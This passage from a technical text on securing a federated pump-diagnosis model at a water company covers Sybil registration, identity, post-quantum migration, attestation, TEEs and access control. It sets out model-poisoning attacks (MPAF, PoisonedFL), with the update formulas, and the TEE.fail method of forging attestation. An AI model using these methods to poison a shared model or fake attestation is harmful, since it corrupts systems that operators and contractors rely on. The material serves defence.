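Federated learning is exposed to this because the aggregator counts each registered name as a separate contributor. Suppose 625 fake gateways join the water company's 1,000 real ones. An invitation to 130 gateways chosen at random reaches 50 fakes on average. The aggregator waits for only 100 replies, and fakes running on a fast server can answer first, so they fill half the places with 38% of the registered names. If every update has equal weight and the aggregator caps each change to a parameter at 0.1, one fake gateway can move that parameter by 0.001. Fifty can move it by 0.05, and the real gateways can cancel this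 only if all of them submit the maximum change in the opposite direction. The size limit that stopped the −5.22 in the earlier example therefore gives little protection against many fake gateways acting together.

Cao and Gong showed in 2022 how little such an attacker needs to know. In their attack, called MPAF, the fake clients have no training data. The attacker picks a useless model $w'$, for instance one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

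$$\Delta = \lambda\,(w' - w_t),$$

which points from the current model $w_t$ towards the useless one, enlarged by a factor $\lambda$. If the fakes have a combined weight of $\alpha$ and the honest updates contribute a weighted sum $H_t$, federated averaging gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + H_t + \alpha\lambda\,(w' - w_t).$$

When $\alpha\lambda = 1$, the current model cancels out and the result is $w' + H_t$. Fake clients with a tenth of the weight need only $\lambda = 10$ to replace the shared model in one round. A cap on update size prevents this one-round replacement, but Cao and Gong found that MPAF still reduced accuracy considerably under such a cap and under the robust aggregation rules of the time.

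Xie, Fang and Gong (2025) noticed that earlier attacks partly cancelled themselves out because malicious updates pointed in different directions from one round to the next. In their attack, PoisonedFL, fake clients choose one random direction and keep pushing that way, adjusting the strength as they go. The attack needs no knowledge of the honest clients, and it broke eight defences on five datasets. Those experiments used classifiers much smaller than a foundation model, so the numbers may not carry over to adapters. But the method doesn't depend on a small model, and the easiest place to stop it is at registration.

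Hardware-bound identity forces an attacker to buy a device for each fake identity. If the company accepts only keys certified by a gateway manufacturer, the 625 fakes require 625 genuine security chips, which would cost $125,000 at an assumed $200 per gateway. This would deter a vandal, though perhaps not a contractor bidding for work worth millions. The attacker doesn't need 625 pump stations, because one computer can run all the chips. The defence also depends on the manufacturer's signing key, since anyone who steals it can certify fake identities without buying gateways.

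Requiring devices to solve a computational puzzle before they join fails because, as Douceur argued, an attacker may have far more computing power than an ordinary device. A puzzle that a pump-station gateway can finish is trivial for a rented server. A cash deposit works better because the amount doesn't depend on a device's computing power, but it is hardest on small contractors, and an attacker who expects to gain more than the deposit will pay it.

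Invitation suits the water company best. The company knows where its pump stations are and can refuse any gateway that doesn't correspond to one, which makes it the central authority that Douceur's argument requires. Someone could bribe the clerk who keeps the register, so a second department should compare the register with electricity bills or maintenance visits. Invitation also doesn't limit the influence of a contractor who really runs 300 stations and so controls 300 honest-looking names. The aggregator can limit it by capping each contractor's combined weight at, say, 10%. The contractor might respond by setting up shell companies, but the water company signs contracts with its contractors, so it is more likely to notice shell companies than fake gateways.

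### Ledgers and anonymous credentials

A contractor may not trust the company, its customer, to control the register. The company could instead publish each station's public key on a ledger held jointly with its contractors, and revoke a key by adding another entry.

The ledger would make entries hard to alter but wouldn't ensure that they are true. If a bribed clerk enters a station that doesn't exist, every contractor receives the false entry. More people might then catch it, since rival contractors have good reason to question a station with no pumps. A signed log that the company publishes and outsiders monitor would give much the same benefit with a simpler system. Li and colleagues list energy use, limited scalability and delays in validating transactions among the drawbacks of blockchains on IoT devices. Delays are especially a problem for revocation, because a station with an old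 copy of the ledger will go on accepting a stolen key. An open ledger, on which anybody may create an identity for free, would bring back the Sybil problem in full.

Rivals could also read the ledger to learn how many stations a contractor runs, and watch connections to see which stations request the most diagnoses. Zero-knowledge credentials address the second leak. They rely on zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The gateway could prove that it holds a valid credential from the water company without disclosing which station it serves. Li and colleagues describe one such protocol, designed for settings like healthcare, that needs no central identity provider. Its developers measured little overhead in checking the proofs, but Li and colleagues think that using it at scale may require special hardware or simpler cryptography.

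Anonymity makes it harder to enforce one update per gateway. If the aggregator can't tell which gateway sent an update, a single gateway can send fifty. A standard fix is for each gateway to attach a tag

$$\tau = F_k(t),$$

where $k$ is a secret inside its credential, $t$ is the round number and $F$ is a function whose outputs look random to anyone without $k$. The gateway also proves, in zero knowledge, that it computed the tag correctly. Two updates from one gateway in the same round carry the same tag, so the aggregator can reject the second. Tags from different rounds look unrelated. But this also stops the policy engine from comparing a gateway's conduct with its past, which is the kind of check that Rose and colleagues prefer. The company would have to choose between the two for each type of request. Anonymous queries and named updates might be a reasonable split, since updates do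 more lasting harm.

### Moving to post-quantum signatures

Each method described so far depends on attackers being unable to forge signatures or similar proofs. Most devices in service use RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in either system. Post-quantum signatures rely on different mathematical problems. NIST published two standards for them in 2024: ML-DSA, based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, based on hash functions, which reduce data to a short fingerprint.

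The main drawback of post-quantum signatures for small devices is their size. In the simplest mutual TLS handshake, each side sends a public key, the issuer's signature on its certificate and a fresh signature over the messages, for a total of two keys and four signatures. The table uses the smallest standard version of each post-quantum method and leaves out the rest of the handshake.

| Signature method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Two keys and four signatures (bytes) |
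|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit elliptic curve | 64 | 64 | 384 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 12,304 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 32 | 7,856 | 31,488 |

Over a poor radio link carrying 10 kilobits per second, the ECDSA material takes about 0.3 seconds to send and the ML-DSA material nearly 10 seconds. This is a serious burden for a sensor that connects to send a 20-byte reading. It matters little for a gateway that trains an adapter, since the rank-8 adapter for just one matrix in the earlier example takes up 32,768 bytes at two bytes per entry, and a model has many such matrices. Computing time is a smaller problem. In the pqm4 project's benchmarks, an ML-DSA-44 signature takes roughly 4 million clock cycles on the ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, which is about 40 milliseconds at 100 MHz.

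Post-quantum signature schemes are also newer than the ones they replace, and AI has begun to test them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no system in production. In November, Anthropic released a theoretical quantum attack on the family of lattices behind ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but still recommends moving to the new standards, because far smaller quantum computers could break existing systems. It also encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations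 and designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly.

The cryptography in pump-station equipment is difficult to replace quickly. A security chip built for elliptic curves may lack the circuitry or memory for ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, and the factory certificate and the key that checks new firmware are often in memory that can't be rewritten. Few organisations have started the transition. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), the head of the security firm Artemis says that RSA-2048 accounts for 95% of the certificates seen across its customers and that none are post-quantum.

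### The December 2026 announcement

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December 2026 that each company, working independently and testing models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet. Because these weaknesses are mathematical, patching the software won't remove them if it keeps the same algorithm. The two companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years early.

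Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they announced pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre's chief technology officer would not identify the algorithms or discuss whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The water company therefore can't tell whether its gateways' keys are affected. The announcement doesn't show that elliptic-curve signatures are broken, but it would be unwise to buy equipment that will depend on them for the next twenty years.

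The US National Security Agency (NSA) had issued advice three days earlier to operators of the most sensitive government networks. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new purchases for those networks must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, and that the NSA wants operators to inventory their public-key algorithms and set priorities for equipment they can't patch. For systems that can't yet change, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Larger keys won't help a chip whose key length was fixed at the factory. gHale reports that the agency singles out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys on which a device's other checks depend, because they may be impossible for operators to update after purchase.

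A practical forgery method would undo much of the benefit of the security chip in a gateway with a permanent key. The chip prevents a thief from reading out the private key, but an attacker who can calculate that key from the public one doesn't need access to the gateway. A forger could also calculate the manufacturer's signing key and issue valid certificates for any number of nonexistent gateways. Each false identity in this Sybil attack would take almost no effort to create, and only the company's own register could block the attack.

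While the old signatures are still secure, each gateway can use its factory identity to enrol a new post-quantum key, stored in ordinary memory if the chip can't hold it. A thief could copy a key stored that way, so the company should require two signatures at each connection, one from the chip and one from the new key. A remote forger would then have to break the new algorithm or steal the new key, and a thief who copied the gateway's memory would still need the chip. Someone who steals the whole gateway still gets both. Once forgery becomes practical, the company can't trust a request to enrol under the old key, and would have to send a technician to each of the 1,000 stations.

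Encrypted traffic needs attention sooner than signatures do, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted updates now and read them later. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to do this. A forged signature is useful only once someone can produce it. The company can often change the temporary key exchange in TLS through a software update, without changing the chip. Matishak and Martin report that the US government's deadlines for its high-value systems follow the same order, with keys due by 2030 and signatures by 2031.

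Re-enrolment can't replace a firmware-checking key stored in a gateway's read-only memory. If an attacker can forge the manufacturer's signature, the gateway will accept any firmware they send. The company can block forged updates sent over the network by placing the old gateway behind a newer one that accepts firmware only with a post-quantum signature. Someone who opens the cabinet and connects a cable could still install forged firmware, so the most exposed stations should get new gateways first.

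## Attestation: evidence of what a machine is running

Attestation is signed evidence of what hardware and software a machine is running. It lets the policy engine check the gateway's software as well as its name. A valid certificate and a fresh signature show that the gateway's key was used in a connection, but not which program used the chip to sign. If someone opens the cabinet at station 412 and installs altered firmware, the chip stays in place and the gateway still authenticates.

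### Attester, verifier and relying party

Manufacturers describe attestation in different terms. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) supplies a common vocabulary built on three roles. The attester is the machine being examined, such as the gateway, and produces the evidence. The verifier evaluates that evidence and issues a signed attestation result. The relying party uses the result to decide what the attester may do. In the NIST design, the policy engine is the relying party.

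The verifier also needs reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce, and endorsements, which are statements that a particular kind of chip measures and signs correctly. Both usually come from the manufacturer. A separate verifier is useful because evidence differs between manufacturers. If the water company owns gateways from five manufacturers, the verifier can translate five formats into one, and the policy engine needs to trust only the verifier's key. But anyone who takes over the verifier can make every gateway look healthy.

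The result can reach the policy engine in two ways. In the passport model, as Birkholz and colleagues call it, the gateway gets a signed result from the verifier, stores it and presents it wherever it needs access. In the background-check model, the gateway sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for an answer. A passport keeps working while the verifier is offline, but a thief who alters the firmware may be able to keep using a stored passport until it expires. The water company could accept passports for queries and require a background check before each update.

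A machine can be healthy without being authorised. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that would admit only the healthy laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. The water company therefore still needs its register of stations.

### Measured boot, step by step

Most evidence about software comes from measured boot, in which each program records a hash of the next one before starting it. For a gateway with a security chip, the process goes as follows:

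1. When the power comes on, the chip sets a measurement register to zeros. The processor starts a small program in read-only memory.
2. That program computes the hash of the boot loader, adds it to the register and only then runs the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel, and the kernel does the same for the program that trains the adapter.
4. Later, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once.
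5. The chip signs the register's contents together with the nonce, using a key reserved for attestation.
6. The gateway returns the signature along with a log of the components it loaded.
7. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, recomputes the register from the log, and compares each hash in the log with the reference values.

"Adding" a hash to the register, which engineers call extending it, means replacing the old contents with

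$$R_i = H\big(R_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big),$$

where $c_i$ is the $i$-th component, $H$ is the hash function, $\|$ joins two strings and $R_0$ is all zeros. The chip has no command for writing a chosen value into the register. Suppose a thief replaces the kernel. The boot loader records the altered kernel's hash before that kernel runs, so the register holds some $R_2'$ instead of $R_2$. The altered kernel can extend the register further, but to reach the expected final value $R_3$ it would need an $x$ with $H(R_2' \,\|\, x) = R_3$. Finding one is infeasible if the hash function is sound.

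The program in read-only memory is one of the places where the chain of verification stops. Nothing measures that program, so the company has to trust the manufacturer.

The nonce prevents a thief from replaying a report recorded before the firmware changed, but the measurements in a new report may still be old. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may generate values at start-up, for instance, and sign them much later. A gateway that started 300 days ago would then sign today's nonce together with 300-day-old hashes, which wouldn't reveal an intruder who has since taken over the program in memory. Restarting the gateway every week would limit this problem, though operators of equipment that runs almost constantly may object.

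A verifier that sends each gateway its own nonce must also keep track of 1,000 nonces. It could instead broadcast one number, which Birkholz and colleagues call an epoch identifier, to the whole fleet every ten minutes. This takes less bookkeeping, but a thief can replay a report until the number changes.

Secure boot, unlike measured boot, checks the manufacturer's signature on each component and refuses to start the gateway without one. Measured boot would record an unfamiliar hash even if the firmware carried a forged signature. But an attacker who can forge the manufacturer's signature may also be able to forge the gateway's attestation signature, if both rely on the same mathematics. Attestation keys therefore need to move to post-quantum algorithms too.

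Keeping the reference values up to date takes continual work. With six gateway models and four supported firmware versions for each, the company has 24 sets of hashes to maintain. If a manufacturer releases an update before the company has the new hashes, gateways that install it will fail the check, while those still running older supported firmware will pass. One of the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* proposes a common format for reference values and endorsements, which would at least let the company load them automatically.

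### TPMs, DICE and trusted execution environments

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that holds measurement registers and keys. Its manufacturer installs a permanent endorsement key. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the TPM signs its reports with separate attestation keys, which limits exposure of the permanent one. The TPM records hashes that other components send it and doesn't measure anything itself. If it is a separate chip, a thief who opens the device's cabinet may be able to send it false hashes, which is a greater concern at the roadside than in an office.

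Many sensors have no room or budget for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme for small devices, needs only a secret $s_0$ in the hardware and a way to lock it. The first program to run reads $s_0$, combines it with the hash of the next component and locks $s_0$ until the next restart. Each layer of software repeats the step:

$$s_i = F\big(s_{i-1}, H(c_i)\big).$$

$F$ is a one-way function, so a layer that receives $s_i$ can't compute $s_{i-1}$ from it. Each layer derives its keys from its own secret. Altered firmware therefore gets different keys and can't sign with the old ones. A TPM, by contrast, will sign a report about altered firmware, and the verifier has to detect the wrong hash. A legitimate firmware update also changes the keys, so an earlier layer that hasn't changed certifies the new key and includes the new firmware's hash in the certificate.

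TPMs and DICE describe a machine's software but don't hide its data from whoever operates the machine. A TEE on a server is meant to do both. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the program that runs many customers' virtual machines on one server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and hardware checks detect tampering. A small security processor on the same chip measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the report. Intel's equivalent is TDX.

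The cloud provider can still switch the virtual machine off, and attackers can still exploit bugs in the customer's own program. The customer also has to trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management. Asad and colleagues describe this as replacing trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode since its H100 generation. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads, explains that such a GPU must be paired with a processor that has its own TEE and anchors the attestation. The GPU contributes a report on itself. In *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to properties of large generative models, that report covers the GPU's configuration, such as its firmware and whether confidential mode is on, so the company needs separate evidence that the server has loaded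 the right adapter. Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only the kernel module was open source, and its account of some other components relies on inference.

| Mechanism | Typical machine | What its evidence covers | Hides data from the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM | Server, laptop or larger gateway | Components loaded at start-up | No |
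| DICE | Sensor or small controller | Layers of firmware, through keys derived from them | No |
| Processor TEE (TDX, SEV-SNP) | Cloud server | Initial contents of a virtual machine | Yes, except against physical attack |
| GPU confidential mode | AI server | The GPU's firmware and settings | Yes, when paired with a processor TEE |

### The gateway checks the cloud

Zero trust applies to the cloud server as much as to the gateway, so the two machines can attest to each other before the gateway sends an update. Birkholz and colleagues point out that whichever machine attests first reveals its evidence to a machine it hasn't yet checked, and that evidence of outdated firmware helps an attacker choose how to attack. The server should go first, because the company can publish the server's software anyway.

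The server's report should include a hash of the public key it uses for the TLS connection. Otherwise an impostor could obtain a genuine report from the real server and pass it to the gateway. Once the gateway has matched the key and the measurements, it sends its own evidence, and the policy engine decides whether to accept the update.

Apple has built a large system around this kind of check. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for AI requests that need larger models than a phone can run. Apple promised that nobody but the user could read the data, including Apple itself. Three measures are meant to make that promise checkable:

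1. Apple publishes the software image of every production version, so that researchers can inspect it, according to the announcement as quoted by 9to5Mac.
2. It records each release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
3. The phone encrypts the key to its request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can open it. Apple's text, as reproduced on ComputerBase, applies this to all code on the server.

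The phone makes this check before it sends any readable data. The log also makes it harder to attack one person with a special version of the software. Apple could still write a malicious release, but phones would refuse it unless it appeared in the log, where researchers might find it. AppleInsider reports that Apple has released source code for building and validating the attestations, and pays for reports of flaws, including those that need physical or internal access.

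In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new workloads would run on Google Cloud, the first time the service had left Apple's own data centres. The new servers combine Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security architecture, while Apple keeps control of software attestation, according to Converge Digest (2026). Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* describes the core security model as unchanged, but there are now more parties to trust. Apple used to design the chips, write the software and run the data centres itself, whereas a phone's request may now depend on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware in a Google data centre. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple's own servers would stay in use and that an updated security guide would follow later that year.

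The water company could copy the arrangement on a small scale. It would publish the source code and hash of each version of the aggregator, and gateways would send updates only to a server that attests to running a published version. A contractor could hire an expert to read the code, build it and compare the resulting hash with the published one. If no contractor does so, the published hash offers little protection.

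### What confidential computing costs

Running a model inside a TEE can leave its speed almost unchanged or cut it by more than a third, depending mostly on the software. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared runs on one server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether the confidential mode was on. They work at Confidential.ai and assumed the hardware was secure.

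| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, unmodified serving software, 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
| One GPU, patched software, 72-billion-parameter model | Usually under 1% |
| Four GPUs, 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, same model and task | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential mode slows the GPU's communication with other chips, but not its calculations. Each time the processor tells the GPU to start a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, a model needed about 185 such commands for each step of generating text, and confidential mode lengthened a step from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. The channel's delays account for about 2.2 of the 2.28 milliseconds added. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Some unpatched software also leaves the GPU idle while it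 waits for an encrypted copy of each result.

When several GPUs share a model, they also have to encrypt the traffic between them. That traffic is heaviest while they process the question, so encryption reduces performance most when answers are short. With eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens (pieces of text) and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A pump diagnosis is short, so the water company could face a loss near the higher figure if it spread a large model over eight GPUs. The small models that its gateways can adapt fit on one GPU and avoid this loss. The training figure matters little here because the gateways do the training.

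An earlier test in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) had a similar result. Losses on an H100 were less than 10% and shrank as the batches and inputs grew. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long attestation itself takes, but the gateway needs to check the server only once per connection, so even a one-second delay would probably be tolerable.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the newest TEEs by observing the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Such equipment had earlier been estimated to cost about $170,000. The attack also requires control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest cloud operator already has.

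The weakness lies in how the processor encrypts memory. If $k$ is the key, $a$ the address and $m$ the data, the memory holds

$$C = E_k(a, m).$$

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value recurs there. If a program handles values from a small, predictable set, the observer can work out which ciphertext stands for which value and then recognise those values when the program uses a secret. Signing software is vulnerable because the private key determines which table entries it looks up.

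Including a number that changes with every write in the encryption would make repeated values look different. Intel's older TEE for personal computers had this protection but covered only 512 megabytes of memory. Server versions cover up to a terabyte, but the redesign dropped this protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't fix existing processors with an update. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

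On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies attestation keys from a computer that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign attestations falsely reporting that software of their choice was running inside a TEE. A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the forger can sign a fresh one. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted private signing keys from OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, running inside a protected virtual machine. This second attack exposes the customer's secrets without any forged report.

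They undermined attestation for NVIDIA GPUs without breaking the GPU. The processor's report is supposed to show that the GPU belongs to the same protected system. They forged that report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as their own. A remote user would have seen apparently valid evidence of confidential computing while the work ran without TEE protection. At the water company, gateways would send their updates to such a server without detecting the problem.

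Intel and AMD had already excluded such attacks from the protections they promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. Asad and colleagues instead see the attacks as confirming that the makers were right to exclude them.

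The makers did document the exclusion, but the company that owns the building usually runs the hypervisor too, so a customer who doesn't trust that company's software still has to trust it with the hardware. For the water company, a TEE still shuts out provider staff who have administrator passwords, but only if they can't physically reach a running server. A TEE in a roadside gateway deserves even less confidence. It may stop malware that arrives over the network, but the company shouldn't rely on it against a thief who takes the gateway and tampers with its hardware.

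### Proving where a machine is

If physical attacks succeed only where an attacker can reach the machine, a verifier also needs evidence of where the machine is. Rezabek and colleagues point out that ordinary attestation certifies what code is running but not where. A dishonest operator could claim to use a guarded data centre while running the server in a garage.

Their remedy is to combine the TEE's report with one from a TPM whose certificate the cloud provider has issued. The protocol ties both reports to the same physical machine, so an operator can't pair a TEE report from the garage with a TPM report from the data centre. The drawback is the delay. Sakurai cites their measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a report from a physical TPM and 300 for a virtual one.

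Sakurai proposes a simpler check based on each processor's unique identifier, which appears in its attestation evidence or in the maker's certificate. The data centre's owner signs a certificate for the identifier of every machine it guards. A gateway would check the ordinary attestation first and then look for a matching owner's certificate, which added about 5 milliseconds in tests. This works even if an attacker has extracted the attestation key from a machine outside the data centre, because the maker's certificate ties that key to a chip that isn't on the owner's list. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) is a draft of a standard format for it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register instead. Sakurai reports that members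 may have to witness a machine in person and that a majority must approve each addition.

For the water company, an owner's certificate is probably the best value. It would protect contractors if the company secretly moved the aggregator to a machine in its own office, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the cloud provider's technicians. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a provider wouldn't risk its reputation by attacking its customers' machines. That is plausible for the firm, but less so for an employee who has taken a bribe.

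A locked building also doesn't help against an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older Milan server processors without touching the hardware. A cautious verifier would refuse reports from those processors wherever they are.

### Three gateways

Suppose the hardware works perfectly and no attestation key has leaked. Three gateways of the same model report to the verifier, which expects a measurement beginning with 7c1e.

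| Gateway | Problem | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A thief has installed altered firmware | 2b90 | Refused |
| B | The firmware is correct, but an intruder has exploited a bug in it | 7c1e | Accepted |
| C | The firmware is correct, but someone is heating the temperature sensor | 7c1e | Accepted |

Gateway A fails attestation because the boot process recorded the altered firmware before running it. The policy engine rejects its updates, and the company sends a technician. Authentication alone would have let the gateway carry on.

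Gateway B loaded the approved firmware. The intruder then sent it a malformed message, which triggered the bug and gave the intruder control of the running program. Nothing on the disk changed, so the hash didn't change, and another report requested with a new nonce contains the same hash. The intruder can now submit poisoned updates from a gateway that still passes attestation.

Attestation becomes useful for gateway B once someone discovers the bug. The company installs corrected firmware across the fleet and removes the old hash from its reference values. Any gateway still running the old version then fails the check. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a similar process for Intel's TEEs. The check identifies gateways that an intruder could have entered, but it can't show whether one did. The company would still have to decide what to do about updates that gateway B sent while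 the bug was unknown.

At gateway C, a contractor's technician has put a heat lamp beside a pump bearing to make it seem worn out, so that the company will pay for a replacement. The sensor correctly measures the heat, and the gateway correctly records the reading, trains on it and signs the update. Attestation rules out altered firmware as the source of the reading, but it can't distinguish a failing bearing from a heat lamp. To do that, the company would have to compare the temperature with other evidence, such as the bearing's vibration or the pump motor's power draw.

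## Access control for a shared model

After identifying a gateway and the software it runs, the water company must still decide what that gateway may do. A single permission for "access to the model" is too coarse, because a shared model creates at least six separate rights.

| Right | Who needs it at the water company | What someone could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Query the model | Gateways and technicians | Draw out information about the training records, or copy the model's behaviour |
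| Download its weights (its parameters) | Gateways that train | Query it without limit or log, or retrain it to remove safeguards |
| Submit an update | Gateways invited to the current round | Poison the model for every station |
| Read retrieved documents | Gateways and technicians, for their own stations | Read a rival's fault records |
| Approve a new version | A few of the company's engineers | Send a bad model to the whole fleet |
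| Act through tools or actuators | Control-room staff and perhaps an AI agent | Damage pumps or interrupt the water supply |

Anyone who can download the weights can also query them on a private computer, where the company can't count the queries. The company can later withdraw permission to query its server, but it can't recall a downloaded copy. This complicates federated learning, because a gateway needs the base model and the current adapter to train. The company could give the weights only to its 300 best-protected gateways and have the other 700 send their queries to the server, but the shared model would then learn nothing from those 700 stations.

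Only people who can't submit updates should be able to approve a version of the model. Otherwise one dishonest employee could poison the model and then release it.

### Roles, attributes and temporary access

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, such as "contractor's gateway" or "release engineer", and assigns roles to people and devices. It is easy to audit, but a role does not depend on circumstances, so a stolen gateway keeps its permissions. Making roles more specific quickly multiplies them. For example, one role for each combination of three device types, four contractors and five regions makes 60 roles.

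Attribute-based access control bases each decision on facts about the requester, the resource and the circumstances. A single rule that a gateway may read a fault record only if both belong to the same station can replace 1,000 station-specific roles. But the decisions depend on the accuracy of those facts, and anyone who can edit the station register can change who can read which records. Listing everyone who could read a given record is also harder, because the list may change by the hour. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST concept paper, lists Next Generation Access Control as a standard under consideration. This standard represents users, resources, attributes and policies as one graph, which should make it easier to determine who can read a record.

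Under just-in-time access, nobody holds a dangerous permission permanently. An engineer who needs to approve a new version requests permission, gives a reason and has that permission for 30 minutes. If someone steals the engineer's password a week later, the account no longer has the permission. But someone has to grant the request when the need arises, which is difficult if a pump fails at night and the station's link is down. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on identity for AI agents, notes that just-in-time access is still far from universal even though zero trust is spreading.

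The water company can combine all three. A role sets the upper limit on a gateway's permissions, attributes determine whether each request within that limit is allowed, and temporary grants are used for approving new versions and controlling pumps.

### A policy for one contractor's gateway

Suppose a contractor runs the gateway at station 412. Its policy might read as follows:

1. The role "contractor's gateway" covers queries, adapter downloads, updates and document reading. It never covers approving versions or controlling pumps.
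2. Every request needs a valid certificate for a station on the company's register. Queries and document requests need an attestation result less than 24 hours old. Downloads and updates need one less than ten minutes old.
3. The gateway may send 100 queries a day.
4. It may download the adapter and send one update only in a round to which the aggregator has invited it. The update must start from the current adapter and stay below the size limit.
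5. It may read only documents about station 412.
6. If its trust score, a number that the company revises with the gateway's conduct, falls below 0.5, the gateway must attest again. It then gets two queries an hour and no downloads or updates until an engineer has reviewed it.
7. The control room always accepts its fault alarms, over a separate channel.

By 10:00 on Tuesday, the aggregator had invited the gateway to the current round. The gateway had attested three minutes earlier, had a trust score of 0.9 and had sent 14 queries since midnight. By 03:00 on Sunday, it had sent 900 queries in an hour, its last attestation was three days old, and its score had dropped to 0.4.

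| Request | Tuesday, 10:00 | Sunday, 03:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose a vibration trace | Allow | Refuse until it attests again, then allow two an hour |
| Download the adapter | Allow | Refuse |
| Submit an update | Allow one | Refuse |
| Read station 412's fault records | Allow | Refuse until it attests again |
| Read station 77's fault records | Refuse | Refuse and alert an engineer |
| Change a pump's speed | Refuse | Refuse |
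| Send a fault alarm | Allow | Allow, marked as unverified |

Sunday's queries may have an innocent cause, such as a flood. The limit of two queries an hour lets an uncompromised gateway keep diagnosing its worst fault. A thief who has kept the approved software running will also pass the new attestation, but can then send at most 48 queries a day, compared with 21,600 at 900 an hour. The policy does nothing about the adapter the gateway downloaded on Tuesday.

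### Micro-segmentation

A policy engine can refuse only the requests that reach it. If the gateways share one ordinary network, a thief at station 412 can attack the gateway at station 77 directly. Micro-segmentation divides a network into small zones and blocks all traffic between them except listed connections. Li and colleagues include it in their framework for zero-trust foundation models.

On a flat network, each of the 1,000 gateways can try to connect to the other 999, which gives an intruder 999,000 possible routes. The company could remove all of these routes by putting each gateway in its own zone and permitting connections only to the enforcement point, the certificate renewal service and a clock. The intruder at station 412 can still attack those three services, and a bug in one of them could let the intruder reach the rest of the fleet, so they need the most careful maintenance.

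Segmentation also matters inside the station because old pump controllers often accept commands from any machine that can send them a message. A small firewall in front of the controller could let the gateway read the pump's speed but allow only the control room to change it. An intruder who took over the gateway could then falsify readings but couldn't use the gateway to control the pump.

The cloud side needs zones too. If the model server, the aggregator and the document database can reach each other freely, a flaw in the model server, which answers queries, may let an intruder write a new adapter.

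Micro-segmentation doesn't stop harm that travels along a permitted connection, such as a poisoned update on its way to the aggregator.

### A model has no rows to refuse

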